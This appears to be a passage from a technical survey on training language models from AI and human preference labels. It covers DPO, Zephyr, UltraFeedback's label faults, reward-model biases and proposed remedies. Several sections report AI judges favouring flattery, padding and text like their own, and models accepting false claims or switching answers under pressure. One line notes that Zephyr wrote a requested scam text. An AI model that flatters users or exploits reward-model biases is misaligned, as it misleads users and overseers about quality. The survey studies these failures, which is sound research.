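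Suppose the labeller prefers summary A of the beach post, and $\beta = 0.1$. If training makes A five times as likely as before and B half as likely, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows tenfold, but the gap is only $0.1 \times \ln 10 = 0.23$ and the predicted preference for A is 0.56. A prediction of 0.70 requires the ratio to grow by a factor of about 4,800. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so raising each one by about 4% in a 200-token answer is enough. Because only the relative change matters, training can make both answers less likely as long as B's probability falls by a larger factor.

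DPO uses no reinforcement learning and generates no new outputs during training, so it takes little compute. But the policy learns only from answers already in the dataset, many of which other models wrote. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares DPO with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. PPO did better by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains.

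### Zephyr

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used DPO and UltraFeedback to train a chat model without any human labels. They started from Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, from the UltraChat dataset. They then took one pair from each UltraFeedback prompt, with the top-rated answer as the winner and one of the other three, chosen at random, as the loser. They chose at random instead of always using the worst answer because they wanted more varied and difficult comparisons. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that the resulting training set has 61,100 pairs. A training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

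Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions that GPT-4 grades. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times as large and trained on extensive human feedback, scored 6.86. Llama 2 Chat was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, at 92.7% to 90.6%. The two had different base models and different training, so these scores don't isolate the effect of using AI labels instead of human ones. Zephyr did show small teams that they could build a competitive chat model for very little money.

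Tunstall and colleagues also tested each stage, with one pass through the data.

| Training given to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Imitating UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Imitating UltraChat, then UltraFeedback's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Imitating UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO alone failed because the model never properly learned the format of a conversation. Adding DPO after imitation training raised the MT-Bench score, but the AlpacaEval gain was well within the margin of error. Further passes over the data helped, and the final model used three. By then it ranked the training pairs perfectly, usually a sign of overfitting, yet its chat scores kept improving.

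GPT-4 supplied the preference labels and also graded both tests. Tunstall and colleagues warn that it favours long answers that may be wrong, and models trained on its own outputs. Zephyr was much weaker at mathematics and coding. It also wasn't trained for safety, and when asked for a scam text message, it wrote one with a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes.

### Faults in the labels

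Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found winning answers in the Zephyr training pairs that had GPT-4's highest overall score, 10, but harsh critiques. It traced the mismatch to about 2,000 faulty examples in UltraFeedback. Tunstall and colleagues describe picking winners by average rating, but according to Argilla the released pairs relied on the overall score. When Argilla switched to the average of the separate ratings, the winner changed for about half the prompts. A model trained on the new pairs with Zephyr's recipe scored higher than Zephyr on AlpacaEval. The faulty scores were too few to explain all the changed winners, so GPT-4 must have rated two or more answers about equally for many prompts.

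*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also attributes part of the noise to near-ties. The paper's reward model matched about 75% of UltraFeedback's labels. Removing the mismatched pairs before training improved the resulting chat models on almost all benchmarks, for both a Llama and a Qwen base model. Some mismatches may have reflected differences in taste, but such consistent gains suggest that many of the removed labels were wrong.

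Another fault is that UltraFeedback's prompts include the questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, which Tunstall and colleagues used to evaluate Zephyr. Zephyr's score of 57.4, against 44.9 for the much larger Llama 2 Chat, may therefore partly reflect training on the test questions. Cui and colleagues removed overlaps with three chat benchmarks and advised others to check for overlaps with other benchmarks.

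Reward models can also learn little about safety from the dataset, because Cui and colleagues deliberately added no conversations about it. In *Helpful or Safe?*, two general-purpose reward models scored the winning answer higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of 500 pairs, while a scorer trained to judge safety did so in only 45.2%, slightly but significantly below chance. A safety scorer has little basis for choosing between two answers when neither is dangerous, so the result shows at most a mild tendency for the safer answer to lose.

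### Feedback or imitation?

Zephyr was trained on demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and preference labels from GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues, a group that included three of DPO's co-inventors, noticed that many open models likewise used a weaker model for demonstrations than for labels. They asked whether the feedback was only making up for poor demonstrations.

The experiments used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations, with answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the feedback pipeline, a model first learned to imitate a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 or Claude chose between an answer by the teacher and one by the model, and DPO trained the model on these choices. The alternative was to train the model to imitate GPT-4 or Claude on every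 prompt. Using only 10% of the demonstrations put the feedback pipeline at little disadvantage, because Llama 7B learned almost as much from 10% of them as from all of them.

The AI model that labelled the training data also judged the finished models on AlpacaEval, using the same prompt. This should have favoured the feedback pipeline, which trains a model to produce responses that this judge rates highly.

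When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, AI feedback raised most models' win rates by more than ten percentage points, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But fine-tuning only on demonstrations from GPT-4 or Claude matched or beat the feedback pipeline for every base model. Feedback added little or nothing when the same model wrote the demonstrations and labelled the preferences.

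Sharma and colleagues use a simulation to suggest one explanation. A student can give any of 100 answers, and its usual answers rank around the 40th percentile, while a teacher's rank around the 80th. The researchers trained the student on 500,000 pairs of its own answers, labelled using the true reward. It improved but remained worse than a model that imitated the teacher, because its pairs contained almost no excellent answers to reinforce. The formula for the best policy gives the same result. If the student writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts and training makes that answer a thousand times as likely, it will still appear only about once in a thousand attempts.

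Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. They swapped two models' preference data, training each on pairs that contained the other's answers.

| Model being trained | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Llama gained 2.6 points from Mistral's answers, which is within the margin of error. It should have gained much more if weak answers in the pairs were the main limit. The base model seems to determine much of what feedback can achieve.

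Sharma and colleagues also tried a separate reward model with Mistral 7B. It picked the labelled winner in 84.2% of held-out pairs, yet PPO raised the policy's win rate by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO. They suspect that their small computing budget limited PPO's gains.

AI feedback did help when the base model was strong and the labeller was better than the teacher. Sharma and colleagues criticise only AI labels. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but a language model can often write an answer more cheaply than it can read and compare two. They also think AI feedback could be more useful if the pairs contained better answers or the aim was safe behaviour.

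### How far the criticism reaches

No people judged the results, and using GPT-4 as the judge may have favored models trained on its answers as well as models trained on its feedback. If GPT-4 rates text higher when it resembles its own, a model trained on GPT-4's answers has an advantage unrelated to quality.

Tunstall and colleagues found that imitating the top-rated UltraFeedback answers made their model worse, while DPO improved it. This shows that comparisons contain information that the winning answers alone don't. It need not contradict Sharma and colleagues' results, because the experiment didn't test imitation of the labeller, GPT-4. Most of the top-rated answers came from weaker models. GPT-4 was one of 17 models in the pool and four answered each prompt, so it wrote an answer for only about 24% of prompts.

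*Unpacking DPO and PPO* finds UltraFeedback to be the best of the preference datasets it tested, and then splits it into answers from the highest-, middle- and lowest-scoring models. The results suggest that GPT-4's choice of winner mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers, so DPO was doing more than copying good answers. But GPT-4 was much stronger than the models being trained, so its knowledge could have reached them through the labels. The abstract attributes improvements of up to 8% in instruction-following and truthfulness to better preference data.

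*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) replaces the strong labeller with a weak model. It trains the weak model on some labelled pairs, uses it to label the rest, and argues that a more capable labeller doesn't necessarily give much better feedback. Google's smallest labeller, which was no larger than the policy, had also produced useful labels.

Imitation also needs a better model to imitate, so a small team in 2023 could copy GPT-4, but OpenAI couldn't train GPT-4's successor that way. Sharma and colleagues' result is strong evidence about how to spend a budget when a better model is available, but much weaker evidence about how to train the best model in the world.

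### Tulu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its training data along with its models. Its *Tulu 3* (2024) addresses a weakness of Zephyr and similar models, which did well on chat tests but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions. It kept UltraFeedback's basic method for producing preference data, with GPT-4o as the rater.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an attempt to modernise that method for the institute's next models. The developers replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with the newer GPT-4.1 and updated the models that wrote the answers. The new pairs brought no gains and sometimes did worse than the older dataset, though GPT-4.1 may not have been the cause, since both changes were made together. The data improved when the developers widened the difference in quality within each pair. Zephyr's developers had done the opposite by not always picking the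 worst answer as the loser.

About half of Olmo 3's preference pairs were labeled without a judge. For these, Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, wrote the winner and Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, wrote the loser. The label assumes that the larger model's answer is better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 124,942 such pairs out of 259,786 in the data for the chat version. Large models also write longer answers, so the developers had to control for length to avoid teaching Olmo 3 that longer is better.

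The same paper partially checks the labels using prompts in which the user takes a position and only one of the two answers agrees. The agreeing answer won 87.3% of the time when the user was right and 10.6% of the time when the user was wrong. At least on this question, the labels mostly favored accuracy over flattery.

Pairing a large model's response with a small model's works better for DPO than for training a reward model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared ways of choosing response pairs, using the same base model throughout and measuring gains in percentage points.

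| Source of the pairs | Average gain of the DPO model on four benchmarks | Gain of the reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| Random pairs from a new pool of answers | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Large Qwen model against small Qwen model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

When each pair compares a large model's answer with a small model's, a reward model can probably fit the labels by recognising which model wrote each answer. This is little help during reinforcement learning, when it must rank two good answers from the same model. With DPO, the developer mostly wants the trained model to write more like the large model and less like the small one.

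The DPO gain also depends heavily on the test. Most of it came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers. The score there rose by 31.6 points, compared with 5.5 on school mathematics and 4.7 on following precise instructions. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested many large-and-small combinations on benchmarks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, and found average changes ranging from a loss of 0.14 points to a gain of 0.82.

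Comparisons made by a model can also pass on preferences that nobody asked for. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) looked at cases where GPT-4o and Tulu 3's base model recommended different brands. DPO on GPT-4o's ratings moved Tulu's choices towards GPT-4o's by 8 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. When asked to pick a sauce, the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model chose pesto in 27% of its answers before DPO and 67% after. A search of Olmo 3's 260,000 pairs found the brands it had come to favour in three winning answers and one losing one.

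## How errors in AI labels pass into the reward model

The faulty scores in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months, until people read the answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how much wrong labels matter by adding them on purpose. Wu swapped the winner and loser in up to half of Anthropic's 160,800 human-labeled dialogue pairs and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the result. Wu then tested all the models on the same 8,552 held-out pairs, whose labels were left unchanged.

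The swapped labels shrank the reward margin, which is the average score of the preferred response minus that of the other. A small encoder (a network that reads text but doesn't write it) with 86 million parameters lost half its margin when 16.3% of the labels were swapped. A Gemma model with two billion parameters lost half at 32.6%. In theory, random swaps halve small score gaps at a rate of 25%, which is between the two results. Larger models may resist noise better, but these two also differ in design.

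Pairwise accuracy moved much less. The table gives the encoder's results.

| Labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy (points) | Pairs ranked differently from the clean model | Correlation between length and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% | 0.15 |

Randomly swapping labels mostly doesn't change which response the reward model scores higher, and accuracy measures only that. A developer without a model trained on clean labels for comparison would hardly notice a 0.9-point drop in accuracy.

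With 50% of the labels swapped, the labels carry no information, yet the scores still correlated with length. The ordinary correlation in the last row is low because the scores are close to zero. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores, was 0.39. Wu compares this with the clean model's 0.16, but that figure is an ordinary correlation. The rise in ordinary correlation from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% swaps is a fairer measure of how noise makes a reward model rely on length.

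Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the clean model. Picking with the clean model raised this score by 0.335, while picking with the 50% model did no better than choosing at random. But the scores each model gave its own picks rose as it had more answers to choose from, even for the model trained on pure noise, so a rising reward is not evidence that the labels were good.

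Which labels were wrong also mattered. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest margins left most of it. The earlier point that errors on close pairs do less harm than random errors applies to an imprecise labeller, which still gets most close pairs right, whereas Wu reversed all of them. It is still surprising that reversing the large-margin pairs did so little harm, since cross-entropy reacts most strongly to labels that contradict a confident prediction.

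### Do labellers notice a swapped choice?

Wu also asked 50 crowdworkers to compare 20 pairs each and explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of these swaps. In 21% of cases they cited details of the rejected response, and in another 34.5% they described the response they had chosen, so they retained some memory of the choice.

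These crowdworkers agreed with the dataset's original labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. That is a more direct sign of unreliability than the 91%. The 91% isn't an error rate for human labels, because the true choice was already on record and the page showed only one response.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models. After each model chose a response and gave its reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. Some models relied on rereading their reasons to detect the error. When DeepSeek-R1's first reply contained only a letter, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure worked on nearly all the models. When Wu said the other response was much better and asked for a second look, the median model switched to it 91.4% of the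 time.

An ordinary labelling pipeline queries the model once per comparison and doesn't challenge its answer, so these weaknesses should affect few AI labels. They would matter if a developer asked a model to review its past labels, or wrote a prompt that revealed the answer the developer hoped for. The output format may do more damage in practice. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had one model judge 500 comparisons twice, changing only the output format from a structured record to a bare number. The two sets of verdicts matched on 47.2% of items. Of the verdicts that switched from one response to the other, 146 moved from A to B and 3 from B to A.

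### Length, formatting and flattery

A reward model can average out random errors in its labels, but it learns consistent ones, even when they are few. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs that had clear winners. The researchers added pairs of responses with identical text, one of which was in bold and falsely labelled the winner. These pairs made up 0.7% of the training data, or about 500 pairs. In another 1.4%, the false winner was formatted as a list instead. The Bradley-Terry model trained on this data scored bold text higher 89.0% of the time and lists higher 92.5% of the time.

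So few labels could produce a formatting bias in the reward model because formatting was the only difference in those pairs that could explain the labels, and few other pairs would have contradicted it. In ordinary data, differences in formatting occur alongside differences in content, so it would take more examples to produce a bias.

Human labels can contain small, consistent shifts too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works through a case where raters' temporary state moves a preference from 0.50 to 0.53 across a whole class of prompts. The fitted reward gap is only 0.12, but under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy makes the favoured kind of response 3.3 times as likely.

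In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured which biases real reward models have and whether people share them. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user), changing as little else as they could. Four reward models scored 100 pairs of answers for each feature, and three people judged each pair. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

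The conflict was smallest for lists, at about 15%, because people also favoured them. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favoured much more than people did. The team also prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose directly, as AI labellers do. These models chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

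The reward models' training data suggests how a moderate preference in the labels becomes a strong one in the model. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. If the responses were otherwise equal, the best-fitting reward gap would be $\ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64$. But a reward model ranks the higher-scoring response first, so any gap in the list's favor would make it prefer the list every time. This happens with human labels as well as AI labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the labels in this sample as human, but some of the training data appears to come from GPT-4, so 65.5% is only a rough measure of people's preference for lists.

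Human labellers seem to have a mild bias towards longer answers. Wu's clean encoder was trained on human labels, and its rewards had a correlation of 0.16 with length. AI labellers vary more. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested favoured padded answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five chose a complete answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time, so some of the preference for length is a preference for complete answers.

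Telling an AI labeller not to favour something doesn't always work. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared responses guided by Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Such biases may also come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on different base models differ systematically in how they weigh values such as success and freedom against love and family.

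### A model's own kind of text

Language models also tend to prefer text like their own. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each picked their own unlabelled answers 45% to 50% of the time. The other two models picked Gemini's answers only 7% to 12% of the time, so quality alone clearly doesn't explain how often Gemini picked its own.

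The preference extends to models trained on a labeller's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge these students against one another. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students in a pair.

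| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score (GPT and Gemini) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

All these students were trained to imitate answers. Li and colleagues also trained students by DPO on pairs that the large models had labelled but not written, and the leakage score fell to 5.2%. This figure is the most relevant here because a DPO policy is also an implicit reward model. It seems that a labeller passes on its preferences less strongly through its labels than through answers it writes.

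The judges did about as well as guessing, or worse, at recognising their students' answers, although a small trained classifier identified the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. The judges were probably responding to familiar style without knowing where it came from.

Human labellers usually wrote neither answer, so they can't favour their own work. They may prefer answers that match their own writing habits, but those habits differ from person to person, so their effects partly cancel out.

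### Errors in fluent answers

Many wrong answers are well written. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge 500 short answers to factual questions, of which 23.2% were correct. Each judge saw the answer first alone, then with the reasoning that had led to it. The percentages below give their results as shares of the wrong answers and of the right ones.

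| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge treated a fluent explanation as evidence that the answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the explanation to find errors, but also treated many correct answers as suspect. When the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more wrong answers after seeing the reasoning. Fluency itself affected the judgments, since nearly all the judges became more likely to reject an answer when true but irrelevant facts interrupted the reasoning.

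They trained no reward model, but the effect on one can be calculated. Suppose one answer in each pair is right, the other is wrong but more polished, and the labeller picks the polished answer unless it detects the error. If it detects the error half the time, each answer wins half the time and the reward gap is zero, so the reward model learns to give correctness and the extra polish equal weight. If it detects the error 14% of the time, the gap is $\ln(0.14/0.86) = -1.8$, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher.

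Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses the same problem for human raters. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another are

$$\ell = \eta + b\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap that the rater would see after careful thought, $b$ is the attention the rater pays to the relevant difference, and $\eta$ is a pull from things that are easy to notice, such as format. If $\Delta = 3$ but $b = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0$, the better response wins only 57% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then treats a large hidden flaw like a trivial difference in quality.

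Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right on every pair. Suppose A is the best answer but hard to check, so raters prefer it to B only 52% of the time and to C only 57% of the time. B and C are easy to compare, and B wins 82% of those comparisons. If each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by total wins. B wins 65% of its comparisons and A wins about 55%, so the reward model ranks B above A.

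People also miss errors, though probably somewhat fewer than language models do. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, measured how often different ways of labelling agreed with reference labels that people had made with better tools. On pairs with uncontroversial answers, language models alone matched 75% of the reference labels and people without AI tools matched 81%. On more subjective pairs, the figures were 63% and 76%. Because people also made the reference labels, the comparison may favour people, especially on the subjective pairs.

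AI judges seem to disagree more with human experts on specialist work. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a detailed marking scheme raised the correlation between an AI judge's marks and human experts' marks from 0.20 to 0.62, but the AI judge still consistently gave AI-written financial work higher marks than the experts did. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), human judges found basic errors of legal reasoning in fluent answers to a Polish qualifying exam, and a language model's grades differed substantially from theirs.

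### When people disagree

Some labels have no single right value. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements between human annotators by cause. They found that most came from vague tasks or different tastes in style, so they should not be treated as random mistakes. Neither Bradley-Terry reward models nor AI judges accounted for these disagreements.

Jha used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts had judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts gave different verdicts half the time, counting ties as a verdict. In the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suspects that reward models inherit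 such differences, but didn't test this.

When one model labels everything, disagreement among people can disappear from the data. Suppose 60% of people prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. Human labels on many similar pairs would preserve that ratio, and the reward model would score brief answers 0.41 higher. With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the best policy would then write brief answers 60% of the time. If a model labels the same pairs and always chooses the brief answer, the labels don't show that 40% of people prefer detailed ones.

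With human labels, too, the disagreement disappears from the policy's answers if the policy trains hard enough. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.41 makes brief answers 58 times as likely as detailed ones, so the 40% who wanted detail hardly ever get it. But the gap in the reward model is still small, and a developer who looks at it can see that the preference was narrow and act on that.

Disagreement between models may help identify contested pairs. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models differed from people, and from each other, mostly on texts that also divided people. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that a model's agreement with an annotator depended mainly on how contested the item was, and much less on the annotator's demographic group. This is some evidence that AI labels don't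 consistently favor one group's views. However, both studies used text-labelling tasks, and their findings may not hold for preferences between chat answers.

Forcing every item to have one correct label also makes it harder to choose a good labeller. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports that a labeller chosen this way can perform up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods.

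### When the evaluator shares the bias

A reward model that has learned its AI labeller's biases still scores well on held-out pairs from that labeller. If the same labeller also judges the finished policy, padding or flattery that it rates highly will raise the policy's win rate. Held-out accuracy and win rate can therefore both improve while people's opinion of the answers gets worse.

Li and colleagues measured this against human verdicts, using pairs where one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it. They also found that AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena, which uses human votes. The difference is in the expected direction, but three models are too few to prove much.

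Using a judge from another company reduces this problem only if that judge has different preferences. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, every large leakage score involved Gemini, while the pairing of GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero. That low score may mean that each model judged the other's students fairly, or that the two models had the same preferences, in which case both would have favoured the same answers and the score couldn't have detected it. Human evaluation has a similar weakness, since a reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels will look better to other crowdworkers than to experts.

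### Remedies and what they recover

Researchers have tested some remedies on reward models and others only on the judges that would supply the labels.

| Remedy | Tested on | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding pairs in which an exaggerated answer loses | Reward models | Conflict with the human majority | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Rewriting answers to remove stylistic habits | AI judges | Leakage score, GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% |
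| Asking for reasoning before the verdict | GPT-4 as judge | Bias towards related models (points) | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| Adjusting verdicts with a held-out set | GPT-4 as judge | Bias towards related models (points) | 17.8 | 7.3 |

For the first remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add a fault such as jargon or padding to losing answers, then trained the reward models to prefer the original winners. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery slightly less, so the new pairs made them penalize both too heavily. The models' RewardBench scores barely changed.

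Length control can also work inside the reward model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a term to the training objective that discourages the reward from depending on length, and stronger settings ranked shorter answers higher. *From Constitutions to Control* instead restricts the signs of the weights in its reward model so that sycophancy can never receive a positive reward. This requires a separate, named weight for each behaviour, which an ordinary neural reward model doesn't have.

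Removing one bias may strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident, and the model's accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. A plausible reason is that expressing doubt takes words, so the model can shorten its answers by leaving the doubt out.

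Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a remedy has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. The policy will write answers that are not in the test, and the bias may now appear only in those. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to rule this out. They recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two starting policies, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of what those policies write.

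Tests on fixed answers can still catch remedies that plainly fail, if they include cases where the bias and people's preferences conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds such a test from public human votes. It keeps only pairs where the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much formatting.

Filtering out suspicious labels has had mixed results. In the experiment with falsely labelled bold text and lists, it only partly reduced the reward model's bias and substantially lowered its RewardBench score. Filters that rely on a reward model's own confidence also keep any error the model has already learned, as the robot experiments with LIV showed.

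In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used stricter checks for a reward model that judges answers about images. They usually drew all the candidate answers to a prompt from one model, so that style would not indicate the winner. They then had GPT-5.2 score the answers both together and one at a time, using a reference answer, and kept only pairs on which both methods gave the same winner. For existing datasets, they had several models vote on the labels that conflicted with the current reward model's scores. The final model averaged 80.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 75.2% for the previous best model, and used about 35% as much data. The gain came from the whole procedure, which also included a new way of using human labels on generated images.

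Voting helps most when the labellers make different mistakes. If three labellers are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all fail on the same pairs, the majority is still right only 75% of the time. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* agreed only moderately, yet their majority vote matched human preferences less often than a single eight-billion-parameter model trained on human labels.

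## Three ways to combine human and AI labels

The eight-billion-parameter model that beat a panel of eight judges was trained on human labels. Few developers can afford human labels for every pair, so they need ways to get more out of a small number. Simply pooling human and AI labels did not improve Google's policy. Researchers have instead used human labels to train the AI labeller, to replace the AI labels most likely to be wrong, and to estimate the labeller's average error and subtract it.

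### Training the labeller

A generative reward model is a language model trained to compare two answers in writing and then name the better one. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B and a dataset of labelled pairs. The model wrote its own judgements of each pair, so nobody had to write example reasoning for it to copy. The researchers then trained it on these judgements with DPO, treating those that chose the labelled winner as preferred and those that didn't as rejected.

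In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained model preferred the longer list because it was more detailed, but the trained model preferred the shorter one because the user had asked for two species.

Mahan and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice, once on UltraFeedback and once on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, which none of the models had trained on.

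| Model | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench reasoning questions, after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, with reasoning | 67.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
| Trained judge, no reasoning | 73–74% | 78.9% | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Trained judge, with reasoning | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

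On familiar data, the Bradley-Terry model did as well as the trained judge or better. On unfamiliar data it did worse, and after training on UltraInteract its accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it had learned clues specific to that dataset. The judge that reasoned kept most of its general ability, although training on UltraInteract lowered its score on RewardBench's other questions from 78.0% to 75.0%.

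Part of the judges' advantage comes from extra computation. Their scores are majority votes over 32 written judgements, while a Bradley-Terry model reads each answer once. After UltraFeedback training, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, more than the 3.0-point gap between the judge with reasoning and the one without.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about human labels than it first appears. Mahan and colleagues present their method as a way to match human preferences, but GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels. The results show that a small judge can learn another labeller's preferences and apply them to new material. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) tests the generative method with pairs that people annotated, and reports that it failed when it started from Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, and worked only with a related model that already reasoned before answering.

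To turn a trained judge's preferences into rewards, the developer has it compare each new answer with a fixed reference answer. The reward is the log-odds that the judge prefers the new answer, so a probability of 0.7 gives a reward of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Unlike a single score, the judge can also express circular preferences, but the reward then depends on the choice of reference.

### Better judges, worse rewards

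In later comparisons reported in *Think Twice* (2025), generative models that write a critique and then a score don't consistently beat ordinary reward models. Generative models trained to reason at length do, but only above about 14 billion parameters.

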